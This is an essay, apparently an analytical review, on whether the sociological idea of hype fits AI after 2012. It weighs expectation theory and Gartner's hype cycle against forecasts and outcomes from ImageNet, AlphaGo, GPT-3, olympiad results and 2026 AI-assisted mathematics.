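# Does the Idea of Hype Fit Artificial Intelligence After 2012?

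## What does it mean to read AI as hype?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computer science that tries to make machines do what people do by perceiving, reasoning and using language. It got its name at a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. Its leading researchers soon began to forecast, often with dates, what their machines would do, and many of the forecasts failed. Twice, the governments and companies funding the work cut back so sharply that people in the field still speak of "AI winters". The hype framing is a general reading of AI that sociologists and historians of technology have drawn from this record. It describes a repeating cycle in which promoters promise too much, money and attention pour in, and disappointment follows.

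Most of what people now call AI was developed after 2012, when a neural network won a well-known image-recognition contest by a wide margin and researchers turned to the method in large numbers. A neural network is a program built from many simple connected units. A computer adjusts the strengths of the connections, one example after another, until the outputs come out right. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a very big neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers compare such systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Whether the idea of hype fits this period depends on what people mean when they call AI hype, and they do not all mean the same thing.

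### Studying expectations

The theory behind the hype framing comes from the sociology of expectations, a branch of science and technology studies, the social science of how researchers and engineers work and what societies do with the results. In this theory, an expectation is a statement or shared belief about what a technology will be able to do. A promise is an expectation that someone puts forward while seeking support to make it happen.

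Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) set out the programme of the young field in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. They defined technological expectations as "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". Sociologists of expectations study what people say about the future while they are still deciding what to fund, build or regulate, before anyone knows how things will turn out. Three years earlier, in *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) had described this approach as a move "from looking into the future to looking at the future". They studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal tissue and organs in human patients, by interviewing people in research, surgery and policy and running focus groups with members of the public. They asked how hopes for the field had changed over the years, and wanted to know how people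 remember old hopes and use those memories when they argue about new ones. They also insisted on distinguishing pictures of the future from the events that follow.

A sociologist who works this way can trace how a promise attracted money and people without asking whether the promise was sound. The omission is deliberate, and it means the theory alone is not enough to judge AI. A promise that failed may have attracted supporters in exactly the same way as one that came true.

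The field has not always kept to this. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars who organised in 2002 to study these dynamics, wrote in *About the network* that as new fields mature, it becomes apparent that early hypes are often "vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes". Only a comparison of promises with outcomes can support this factual generalisation, and the usual case studies do not provide one. Brown and Michael, for example, chose xenotransplantation because expectations about it had changed so much. That suits a study of expectations, but a case chosen this way is a poor basis for estimating how often promises fail.

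The case studies do describe the mechanisms behind hype. In *Social Dynamics of Expectations and Expertise*, Dandurand, Claveau and colleagues (2020) collected the field's main propositions and then spent 18 months with a humanitarian organisation that was building an AI-based mapping system. Two of the propositions matter a good deal for AI. First, people's own expectations can differ from what they think everyone else expects. For example, a humanitarian worker may think machine learning is a waste of the organisation's money and still know that colleagues expect a lot from it. Second, knowing a technology well does not make someone a good judge of what it will do in the world. Engineers tend to underestimate the work of moving a system from a controlled setting into a workplace, and they often have a strategic reason to sound confident. Both points concern the use of a technology more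 than its performance in tests, so they give much stronger grounds for expecting specialists to be too optimistic about AI in hospitals or on roads than for expecting them to be wrong about next year's benchmark scores.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

The field's central mechanism goes back to *Promising technology* (1993), the doctoral thesis of the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente. Van Lente argued that promises turn into requirements at several connected levels, from the single laboratory up to national policy.

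An engineer says that a new battery chemistry could double the range of an electric car. The claim is too general for anyone to refute yet, and the benefit is one that many people want.

A ministry opens a funding call. A carmaker starts a small programme, mainly because a competitor has started one. Its managers can justify the programme without believing the engineer, as long as others seem to, because missing a real advance would cost far more than a few years of modest research.

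The money creates a protected space, where work that would lose in open competition can continue. For some years the engineers have laboratories, staff and a budget, and nobody asks them to show a product that beats the batteries already on sale.

By this stage, the funding call has turned "could double" into a target with a date, the carmaker has planned a model around that target, and the engineer who made the hopeful remark has to meet it. Funders check progress against milestones. If the results are good, the engineers can promise more and ask for more. If they fall short, the engineers must explain the gap, lower the promise or lose their backers, and then the cycle begins again.

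*The past futures of techno-scientific promises* (Joly and Le Renard, 2021) describes how such promises make a new technology look necessary or highly desirable and line up many actors behind one future. Sociologists call this performativity, meaning that a statement can change the future it describes. Every step above can happen even if the engineer's first claim is true and the battery doubles the range on schedule.

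AI went through this cycle twice before 2012, and it ended badly both times. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) recounts both cases in the United States. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, told a society of operations researchers with close military ties that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected that this was "not scientific writing". The Pentagon's new research agency, ARPA, took notice and funded Simon, Newell and other pioneers at unprecedented levels for a decade, then began cutting their funding in the early 1970s when the promised machines had not appeared. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that researchers felt unable to promise less in a new proposal than in the previous one, "so they promised more". The second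 boom began when Edward Feigenbaum, a student of Simon's, toured American computer science departments to warn of Japan's $500 million Fifth Generation computer project. Within a few years the United States had a billion-dollar programme, Europe one of $1.5 billion and Britain one of $500 million. Much of the hope rested on expert systems, programs that model the specialised knowledge of doctors, chemists and other professionals. They did not perform as their makers had promised, and by the late 1980s the boom was faltering. Garvey's claim that the booms "have always been followed by busts" is based on these two cases.

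### Two things that people call hype

In ordinary speech, to hype something is to exaggerate what it can do. Market analysts often use the word for a surge of interest in a technology followed by a slump. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, point out that the term is used both in business, where consultancies sell hype models to help clients time their investments, and in academic work, where sociologists study the effects of expectations.

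Exaggeration and waves of attention require different evidence. To show that a claim was exaggerated, one must compare it with what was known at the time and show that the speaker was more confident than the evidence allowed. To show a wave of attention, one counts headlines, investments or conference papers, whether or not the claims were true. Exaggeration and attention often do not rise and fall together. Internet shares collapsed after 2000 while the number of people online kept growing. In the 1980s, industrial robots fascinated journalists and ministers, while the programmable logic controller, a device that runs factory machinery, drew very little notice but arguably changed more workplaces.

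Scholars of hype sometimes blur the word's different senses. Dandurand and colleagues at one point write of "expectation-building—or hype" as a normal part of any innovator's strategy. By that definition every promise is hype, including the ones that innovators keep. This does no harm in a study of how innovators recruit support, but a reader who sees the word in a headline will take it to mean that somebody exaggerated. Neither a surge of investment in AI nor a later fall is evidence of exaggeration. A prediction that comes true may still have been exaggerated, if its author presented a wild guess as a certainty.

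### Gartner's curve and the tests of it

The best-known picture of hype is a curve that Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the technology consultancy Gartner, drew in 1995. It plots expectations against time. After a technology trigger, expectations climb steeply to a "peak of inflated expectations", drop into a "trough of disillusionment", rise again along a gentler "slope of enlightenment" and level out on a "plateau of productivity". Gartner publishes new charts every year that place dozens of technologies along the curve.

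The curve combines both senses of hype. Its height shows the level of expectations, and the word "inflated" implies that they are too high. The curve also forecasts that expectations will recover after they fall. People tend to overlook this forecast, but a client who buys in the trough is betting on it. Pollock and Williams (2026), in *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, found from interviews with Fenn that the chart began as a warning to buyers and later became a guide to timing, in which the trough can be a good time to buy.

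In August 2024, Gartner placed generative AI, the family of systems that produce text, images or code, past the peak of its hype cycle (Gartner, 2024). The firm's analyst Arun Chandrasekaran explained that business interest was moving from excitement about the underlying models to uses that earn a return. This describes the mood of corporate buyers and does not measure what the models could do that summer or whether they were improving.

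Several people have checked the curve against real technologies and found that it fits poorly. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies in the firm's reports. They suggested that peaks, disappointments and recoveries do occur, and that researchers could study them within older models of how technologies mature. The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of the annual charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). According to a short summary, *Worth Reading* (2020), he found that many technologies on the charts died, some progressed without attracting attention, and major ones went unnoticed even as they were becoming mainstream. Mullany's work is an informed practitioner's review, not a statistical study, but the last finding is important because anyone who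 studies only the technologies that drew excitement will find many disappointments and miss the advances that people failed to expect.

According to the Wikipedia article *Gartner hype cycle*, *The Economist* estimated in August 2024 that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from excitement through despondency to wide use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. These estimates are rough and depend on which technologies one counts. If they are even approximately right, one can predict little about where a technology will go next from its position on the curve. AI also looks unusual by these estimates, because it had recovered from a slump twice.

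### AI as a "promising technology"

Two German sociologists, Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski (2023), asked, among other things, why interest in AI never died for good. In *Technologieversprechen Künstliche Intelligenz*, they studied AI in West Germany and then in the reunited country from the 1970s on, using policy papers, research literature and 16 interviews with experts, three of them veterans of the first generation. They accept that each upswing required faster computers, more data and better methods, but deny that these are enough to explain it. They describe AI as a "promising technology" in van Lente's sense. In every phase, they argue, somebody renewed and adapted the promise that AI would solve pressing economic or social problems, and this brought in the next set of funders.

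The German case shows how much the cycle can vary from place to place. In February 1975 about 30 scientists met in Bonn and agreed to circulate a newsletter, whose first issue Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski treat as the founding promise of German AI. For years the group worked in a niche within established computer science, which the federal government's data-processing programmes were already funding. This niche was a protected space of the kind van Lente had described. It grew during the first AI winter in the United States and Britain, which hardly affected the German researchers, and German AI went through its own winter around 1990.

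Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski write that a promise can recruit people only if it connects believably with the current state of research. Otherwise, people will dismiss it as the fantasy of a few enthusiasts. But then technical results explain part of the recruitment that the theory credits to promises. The mathematics of neural networks, for example, dates from the 1940s and the first attempts to build them from the 1950s, so the promise was available for decades. Something other than the promise has to explain why it persuaded so many more people after 2012, and better results are the obvious candidate.

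A year later, Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski (2024) sharpened their criticism in *Promises and Myths of Artificial Intelligence*. They object that "AI" is a vague umbrella term, that its promoters assume technology spreads by its own momentum, and that forecasts of economic and social benefit rest largely on surveys of experts and can never be validated. They quote the computer scientist Erik Larson: "The story is not testable." Yet they also call it indisputable that AI has had considerable success, and they grant that machines have passed human ability in many fields or are about to. They dispute that these abilities will bring sudden change in every part of life, and expect AI to spread slowly and incrementally instead. That is also a testable forecast, so it is hard to see why the forecasts they criticize should be untestable. An expert survey that attaches dates to particular achievements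 can turn out to be right or wrong.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) examines the promise of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do any intellectual task a person can. He finds Gartner's curve, which earlier scholars had called a folk theory and criticised as inaccurate, of little use and proposes a new category, "deep hype". Ordinary hype is short-lived because people notice when the promised delivery date arrives. Deep hype attaches to promises that civilisation will be transformed at some unspecified time. These promises are nearly impossible to verify in the present, so the excitement can last as long as investors stay interested.

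The paper examines statements and documents by leading figures in AGI and sorts the uncertainties that sustain the promise of AGI. Some concern AGI itself, since nobody agrees on what it is, what it would be for, or when it might arrive. Others concern its effects on government, the economy, international relations and human survival. On this view, vagueness helps a promise survive. The makers of a narrowly defined product such as insulin have little room to reinterpret a failure, while the promoters of a broad vision can change the product and keep the vision. Venture capital fits this pattern well because it routinely funds companies that have ambitious visions of the future but no profits yet.

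The paper explains persuasively why undated promises are hard to discredit, but it does not show that they are inflated. Its abstract describes AGI as lacking technical feasibility, whereas its introduction says only that the feasibility is strongly disputed. Showing that a contested prospect is inflated requires weighing the evidence for and against it, which this theoretical paper about rhetoric does not do. The difficulty of verification limits critics too, because if no present observation can confirm a promise about AGI, none can show it to be false. Critics can still show that a speaker was more confident than the evidence justified, and near-term claims with a date and a test attached are far more useful for this than the distant vision.

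### What could count against the framing

Some versions of the hype framing claim so little that they cannot be wrong. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski end the summary of their 2023 study by saying that the next AI winter may not be imminent, but past experience suggests that not all of the promises or fears about AI will come true. Some of those promises and fears contradict one another, so this prediction would hold whatever happened.

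Stronger versions of the hype reading make predictions that could prove false. If exaggeration is the characteristic fault of the field, most promises with dates should have failed, and forecasters with nothing to sell should have come closer to the truth than promoters. If AI moves in cycles, the boom that began around 2012 should end in a collapse of funding like the earlier two. Single cases are weak evidence either way. Dandurand and colleagues mention an AI promise that its makers kept, Google's suggested replies to emails, and still consider public talk about AI overconfident. Missed deadlines are common in every branch of engineering, so a few do not set AI apart.

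A defender of the hype framing can also respond to promises that came true by saying that the success came years late, that it happened on a benchmark and helped nobody, or that it happened only because belief in the promise attracted the funding. Any of these replies may be correct in a given case, but a defender who may use all of them, in every case and after the fact, is no longer making a claim about AI in particular. Pollock and Williams report that most scholars think hype and substance can be told apart only in hindsight. They disagree, and hold that skilled analysts can judge which promises are more plausible while the outcome is still open, though they admit that the evidence for this is still thin. Even if hindsight is necessary, more than a decade of it is now available for the period after 2012. Before anyone turns to that record, a defender of the hype framing should say what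 would count as evidence against it.

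## Which AI results since 2012 came sooner than experts expected?

Some AI results since 2012 came sooner than experts expected. If exaggeration were the characteristic fault of AI, its results would mostly come later than people had said, or not at all. Five of the best-known early results are the 2012 ImageNet contest, the victories of the Go program AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3, the gold-medal scores at the 2025 mathematical olympiad and the research mathematics of 2026. People remember these cases largely because they were surprising, so they don't show how often AI beats expectations. But we can still ask what different people expected, and whether those building each system had promised the result or were also surprised.

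### ImageNet, 2012

ImageNet is a collection of millions of photographs, each labeled with what it shows. Starting in 2010, a group of academics ran a yearly contest using part of it. Each team trained a program on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and the program then made five guesses about each new photograph in a test set. Its error rate was the share of test photographs for which all five guesses were wrong. The lowest error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011.

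Published forecasts of the 2012 result are hard to find, so the best guide to what specialists expected is this slow trend and the methods they chose. Most teams entered programs that looked for visual features people had designed by hand. Few researchers in the field favoured neural networks. In the spring of 2012 Yann LeCun, who had built networks that read handwritten cheques in the 1990s, withdrew a paper from the leading computer-vision conference and complained in an open letter that reviewers there were likely to be "clueless or hostile" towards such methods. LeCun was aggrieved, but the methods used in the contest support his complaint.

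Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported that their network won that year's ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15.3%, more than ten percentage points lower than the previous year's winner. The runner-up had 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so no other team had improved on that result.

The winners, two students and their supervisor in Toronto, had not publicly promised anything of the kind. In their paper, they did expect that faster chips and bigger datasets would be enough to improve the results further. They were right, and by 2015 the winning error rate was below 4%. The result also had a precedent in 2011, when a neural network from a Swiss laboratory beat human volunteers at recognising German traffic signs. Traffic signs are much easier to recognise than photographs of a thousand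 kinds of object, but a specialist who took that contest seriously would have been less surprised a year later.

### AlphaGo, 2015 and 2016

Go has far more possible positions than chess, and counting the pieces doesn't show who is ahead. For *The Mystery of Go, the Ancient Game That Computers Still Can't Win* (2014), Alan Levinovitz asked Rémi Coulom when a machine would beat a top professional on equal terms. Coulom had written Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs, which had just beaten a professional with a four-stone head start. He answered "maybe ten years" and said he didn't like making predictions.

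A computer program beat top professionals at Go sooner than experts expected. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the previous decade, by four games to one, though Lee had expected to lose one game at most.

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* that people had thought a program's win over a professional Go player was at least a decade away. DeepMind had an interest in making the win seem to have been far off, but Coulom, who had no such interest, had given the same estimate before AlphaGo was public knowledge.

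AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who would win from a given position, and it combined the two with a search through possible continuations. Part of this method had been published by the end of 2014, when a team that included two people who later helped build AlphaGo showed that a neural network could pick the move an expert had played 55% of the time. Coulom's estimate was reasonable in May 2014 but out of date by the end of that year, though many people were still repeating it a year later.

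DeepMind had not promised a victory by any date. It kept the match against Fan Hui secret for three months, until the paper was ready.

### GPT-3, 2020

GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, was surprising because of how it learned tasks. Until then, teams usually trained a language model further on thousands of examples of a single task, such as translation, question answering or arithmetic. Without further training, GPT-3 could often pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, the text a user gives it to continue.

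OpenAI's previous model had shown a weaker form of the same ability. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) called its performance without further training "still far from use-able" for practical purposes. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger, with 175 billion adjustable connection strengths. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reported its results on dozens of tasks. With some examples in the prompt, it answered 71.2% of a set of trivia questions correctly, about as well as systems built for the purpose. It got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of three-digit ones. The next-largest model in the series got two-digit sums right only half the time. GPT-3 failed at other tasks, such as judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, where it did no better than chance.

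GPT-3 is the hardest of the five cases to score, because hardly anyone had predicted when a model would learn from a prompt. OpenAI's researchers had published scaling laws a few months before, which let them forecast how well a bigger model would predict text, but nobody could use these laws to work out which tasks it would be able to do. Its reception can still be compared with its promotion, and here the usual roles were reversed. The philosopher David Chalmers called GPT-3 one of the most interesting and important AI systems ever produced. Sam Altman, who ran the company selling it, wrote on Twitter in July 2020, during a large wave of attention, that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much" and that the model still made very silly mistakes. Altman may have been managing expectations, which is also a way of promoting something, but his public claim was still that people were exaggerating.

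### The olympiad, 2025

Most forecasters in a 2022 tournament thought an AI was very unlikely to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In this yearly contest, the best school pupils in the world attempt six problems. In 2024 AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, solved four. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five, just enough for a gold medal.

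OpenAI's Noam Brown said the result had also surprised many researchers at the company. His colleague Alexander Wei, who announced the result, recalled predicting in 2021 that AI would score 30% on a benchmark of much easier competition problems by July 2025. At the time, Wei thought everyone else was too optimistic.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the two models' olympiad medals revealed almost no new ability. The argument rests on the difficulty of the problems, which Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, rates from 5 to 50. The five problems that the models solved were rated between 5 and 25. Neither model found the right answer to the sixth, which was rated 50, a level that only two other olympiad problems had reached since 2000.

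Other systems had already solved harder problems. In May 2025 a Google model solved a problem from the American national olympiad rated 30 for difficulty, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. A model already on sale to the public solved the contest's 25-rated problem when given four tries. The contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so it could not show whether the new models were better than these earlier ones. Epoch AI credited the new models with reliability, because each had only one submission and made no logical errors in five long proofs written in ordinary language, which no computer could check.

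By July 2026, Epoch AI stated in *About FrontierMath* that AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own. The 2025 article's reading of the exam still looks correct, and it explicitly left open that the models had abilities the exam could not reveal. Its title would have badly misled anyone who took it to mean that progress was slow, but the article did not make that claim. If anything, the enthusiasts had the weaker case, even though events favoured them. Anyone who declared in July 2025 that the gold medals proved AI would soon succeed at research mathematics made a true prediction, but with more confidence than five medium-hard school problems could support.

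The reliability may have mattered more than it seemed at the time. A single unsound step invalidates a research proof, however good its ideas, and such proofs can run to hundreds of pages.

### Research mathematics, 2026

The year's successes followed an embarrassing false claim. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and a website tracks which are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of them. It had actually found solutions in published papers that the website's keeper did not know about. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the company faced a backlash and Weil deleted his post. The announcement was hype in the plain sense, and a few minutes of checking would have prevented it.

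Specialists had good reasons for their modest expectations at this point. In the spring of 2025, a team of mathematicians had tried AlphaEvolve, another Google system, on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved slightly on the best known answer in 23 cases and matched it in 36. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a member of the team, thought an expert in the right area could have found any one of the improvements with some effort. Before the results of 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that models had "not really succeeded in solving problems where creativity is required".

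In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart. On 1 August the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least ten years. Mathematicians from around the world met in Philadelphia between these dates, and they disagreed about what AI would do next. A reporter spoke to more than 20 of them for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, and found many optimistic that AI would continue to help them with literature searches and technical details. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, expected mathematicians to supply new theories and ideas while AI worked out some of the details. Jacob Tsimerman, who had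 won one at the same ceremony, expected AI to become "robustly superhuman" at the whole job "very shortly". He was about to start working on safety at OpenAI, which itself promotes AI.

In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The problem is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* noted that people had solved only one of the others. The controversy was about credit, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on a rival proof.

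#### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release over the following days in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems that nobody had been able to solve. It presented full solutions to 63% of the 372, or roughly 234, and solutions of special cases for another 27%. So the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried, and OpenAI published work on about 9%. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

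Some of the results contradicted specialists' expectations about the answer as well as its timing. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) highlighted a question about quantum computers that he had helped to pose in 2007. The model's answer was the opposite of what most people in the field had expected. The release also contained a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which would settle how hard it is to solve a large family of optimisation problems even approximately. Many of Aaronson's colleagues had doubted the conjecture. A day after the release, hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs.

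Several mathematicians described their surprise in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Tim Santens had regarded one of the theorems, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, as "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems of group theory among the solved problems, and had expected this to happen perhaps a year later, a much smaller error than Coulom's eight years. By 2026 specialists who used the systems were updating their expectations every few months, and some still underestimated how soon results would come.

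The errors came to light quickly. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traced all three withdrawals to one wrong sign, which broke one paper's argument and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more manuscripts that needed repairs, which they considered normal for work of this difficulty. For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step and catch errors such as a wrong sign. The remaining proofs could not be fully checked until people read them.

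To judge the release as promotion, readers need to know what OpenAI disclosed. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company gave the number of problems it had attempted and the average computing effort per result, equivalent to about three hours of its most expensive chatbot subscription. It published the prompts for only ten results, along with summaries of the model's reasoning. It did not release the model, so outsiders could not repeat the exercise. The mathematician Henry Wilton complained to Proofs and Prompts that OpenAI had shared neither its failure rates nor how it selected the problems. The complaint about failures is largely unfair, since readers can work out the rate from the 372 results and 4,000 problems attempted. Wilton has a point about selection, because OpenAI did not explain it in the announcement, and a success rate depends heavily on which problems are tried.

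Even so, the October claim was a great improvement on OpenAI's earlier practice because it included the number of attempts, which makes it less impressive but much more informative. When OpenAI published its ten results in August, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that it had not said how many attempts had failed, so readers could not tell whether it had succeeded ten times in ten tries or ten times in a thousand.

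#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 10 August 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that an employee had given its model Claude the "unreasonable challenge" of proving the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the share of these zeros known to lie where the hypothesis puts them from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution than the week before.

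On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search, starting from a simpler setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean.

A proof this long is useful only if the checking can be trusted, so volunteers began testing the checking at once. They had to rule out that the code proved a different statement resembling the Riemann hypothesis, and that a bug had let a false step through. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did this. The statement comes from a shared library where number theorists had already vetted it, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's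 theorem matches it exactly. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been mathematically proved unable to accept a false one. The communities declared full confidence in the result a day after its release.

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) collects forecasts made before the solution, which hardly anyone had expected in 2026. Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

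Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, a Stanford mathematician revealed that Alessandro Maria Masullo had drafted a 900-page proof without help from AI, which mathematicians are still checking. If it holds up, the problem was about to be solved anyway, and part of the surprise was about the Riemann hypothesis rather than AI. The estimates of what AI could do would still have been too low, but the AI proof would be a poorer measure of how far AI had moved ahead of people.

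No one has extracted an explanation from the 17 million lines either. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) quotes Alpöge calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Tao told the Philadelphia meeting in July that mathematics was "very, very close" to having a major result that no human could understand. His forecast came true in four months, much faster than the forecast about the hypothesis itself.

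#### A count that no company chose

Famous single results and company-compiled lists leave room for selection bias. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, avoided this by ranking open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them, then counting how many had been resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when at most four were resolved in any one year.

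In the same data, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, and about a quarter of what humans had achieved in the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share, 21%, in the October release. These figures don't suggest that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which is a common reason for playing down the results. Finding a counterexample can be a matter of searching through many candidates, whereas a general proof has to cover every case.

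Counting mentions measures how much mathematicians talk about a problem, which is not quite the same as how hard or important it is. A conjecture with a memorable name will get more mentions than an equally deep one without one. But the ranking reflects what mathematicians chose to write about, and a jump from at most four a year to 32 in half a year is far too big to be a quirk of the ranking.

### Which of these had anyone promised?

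Nobody had sought support by promising the ImageNet result, AlphaGo's victory or GPT-3's way of learning, and none of the builders had told funders or the public to expect these results by a particular date. DeepMind had been raising money for years, but for a very general ambition to build intelligent machines. In two of the three cases, outsiders learned of the attempt only after it had succeeded.

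The olympiad gold is closer to a stated goal reached early. Researchers had set the goal in 2019, and a trading firm put up a $10 million prize fund in 2023. After AlphaProof narrowly missed gold in 2024, another attempt was certain. But none of this showed when the goal would be reached, and the people at OpenAI who reached it had not expected to do so in the summer of 2025.

Dated promises do exist for the mathematics of 2026. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei described a "powerful AI" that would prove unsolved theorems, and wrote that it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of novel insights. Both men had companies to finance. Both were right about mathematics, Amodei at the earliest date he had named, though his essay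 also promised a good deal outside mathematics. Tao, who had nothing to sell, had already made a similar forecast in *Embracing Change and Resetting Expectations* (2023), where he expected the AI of 2026, properly used, to be a "trustworthy co-author" in mathematical research.

None of the three statements named a theorem, and the same people and companies were far more cautious about particular theorems. Tao had 2050 in mind for the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic called the task unreasonable about a hundred days before its own employee completed it.

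## How far off were the forecasters, and in which direction?

Forecasting tournaments and expert surveys give better evidence than a few famous cases, because their organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers, and every participant has to name a date, a quantity or a probability. In 2021 and 2022, forecasters greatly underestimated progress in language models. They did much better on the benchmarks of 2025 but badly underestimated how much money AI companies would take in. They tended to overestimate progress in robotics and games.

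### Scoring a probability

A 30% forecast can be reasonable even if the event happens, so researchers look at many forecasts together. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and so on.

The Brier score measures the error of each forecast. It is the squared difference between the probability, written as a decimal, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Perfect forecasts score 0, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

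An AI won olympiad gold in July 2025. In a large forecasting tournament three years earlier, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists in the subject 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Their squared errors are (0.023 − 1)², about 0.95, and (0.086 − 1)², about 0.84. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. If no AI had won gold by then, the same two forecasts would have scored 0.0005 and 0.007, much better than the 50% forecast, which would still have scored 0.25.

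An event with a true chance of 2.3% still happens about once in 43 tries, so this question alone doesn't show that the superforecasters were badly calibrated. The two groups have nearly equal Brier scores, although the specialists gave the event almost four times the probability. Some tournaments instead use a logarithmic score, which penalizes forecasters much more heavily when an event they considered almost impossible happens.

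### What AI researchers expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a May and June 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers estimated when 32 tasks would become feasible for AI. As a group, they gave even odds that AI could fold laundry as well as a shop worker within 5.6 years, write a good high-school history essay within 9.6 years, and match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, within 33.8 years.

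Levermore (2023) scored these forecasts six and a half years later. He judged that AI had met ten of the 32 milestones, while the researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, and it would have been clearly worse if they had expected every milestone to take 50% longer or correspondingly less time. On average, then, they had the pace about right.

A score of 0.21 is less impressive than it sounds. Anyone who had given every task a 31% chance (ten out of 32) would have scored the same, although nobody could have known that figure in 2016. Levermore also rounded most of the probabilities down, which he says was unfair to the researchers. Some of the verdicts are also debatable. A few months after ChatGPT appeared, Levermore decided that AI could not yet write the history essay, but the grantmaker Ajeya Cotra, in a review for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, credited ChatGPT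 and its successor GPT-4 with that task. Reversing this verdict would raise the score to 0.24, about as bad as flipping a coin.

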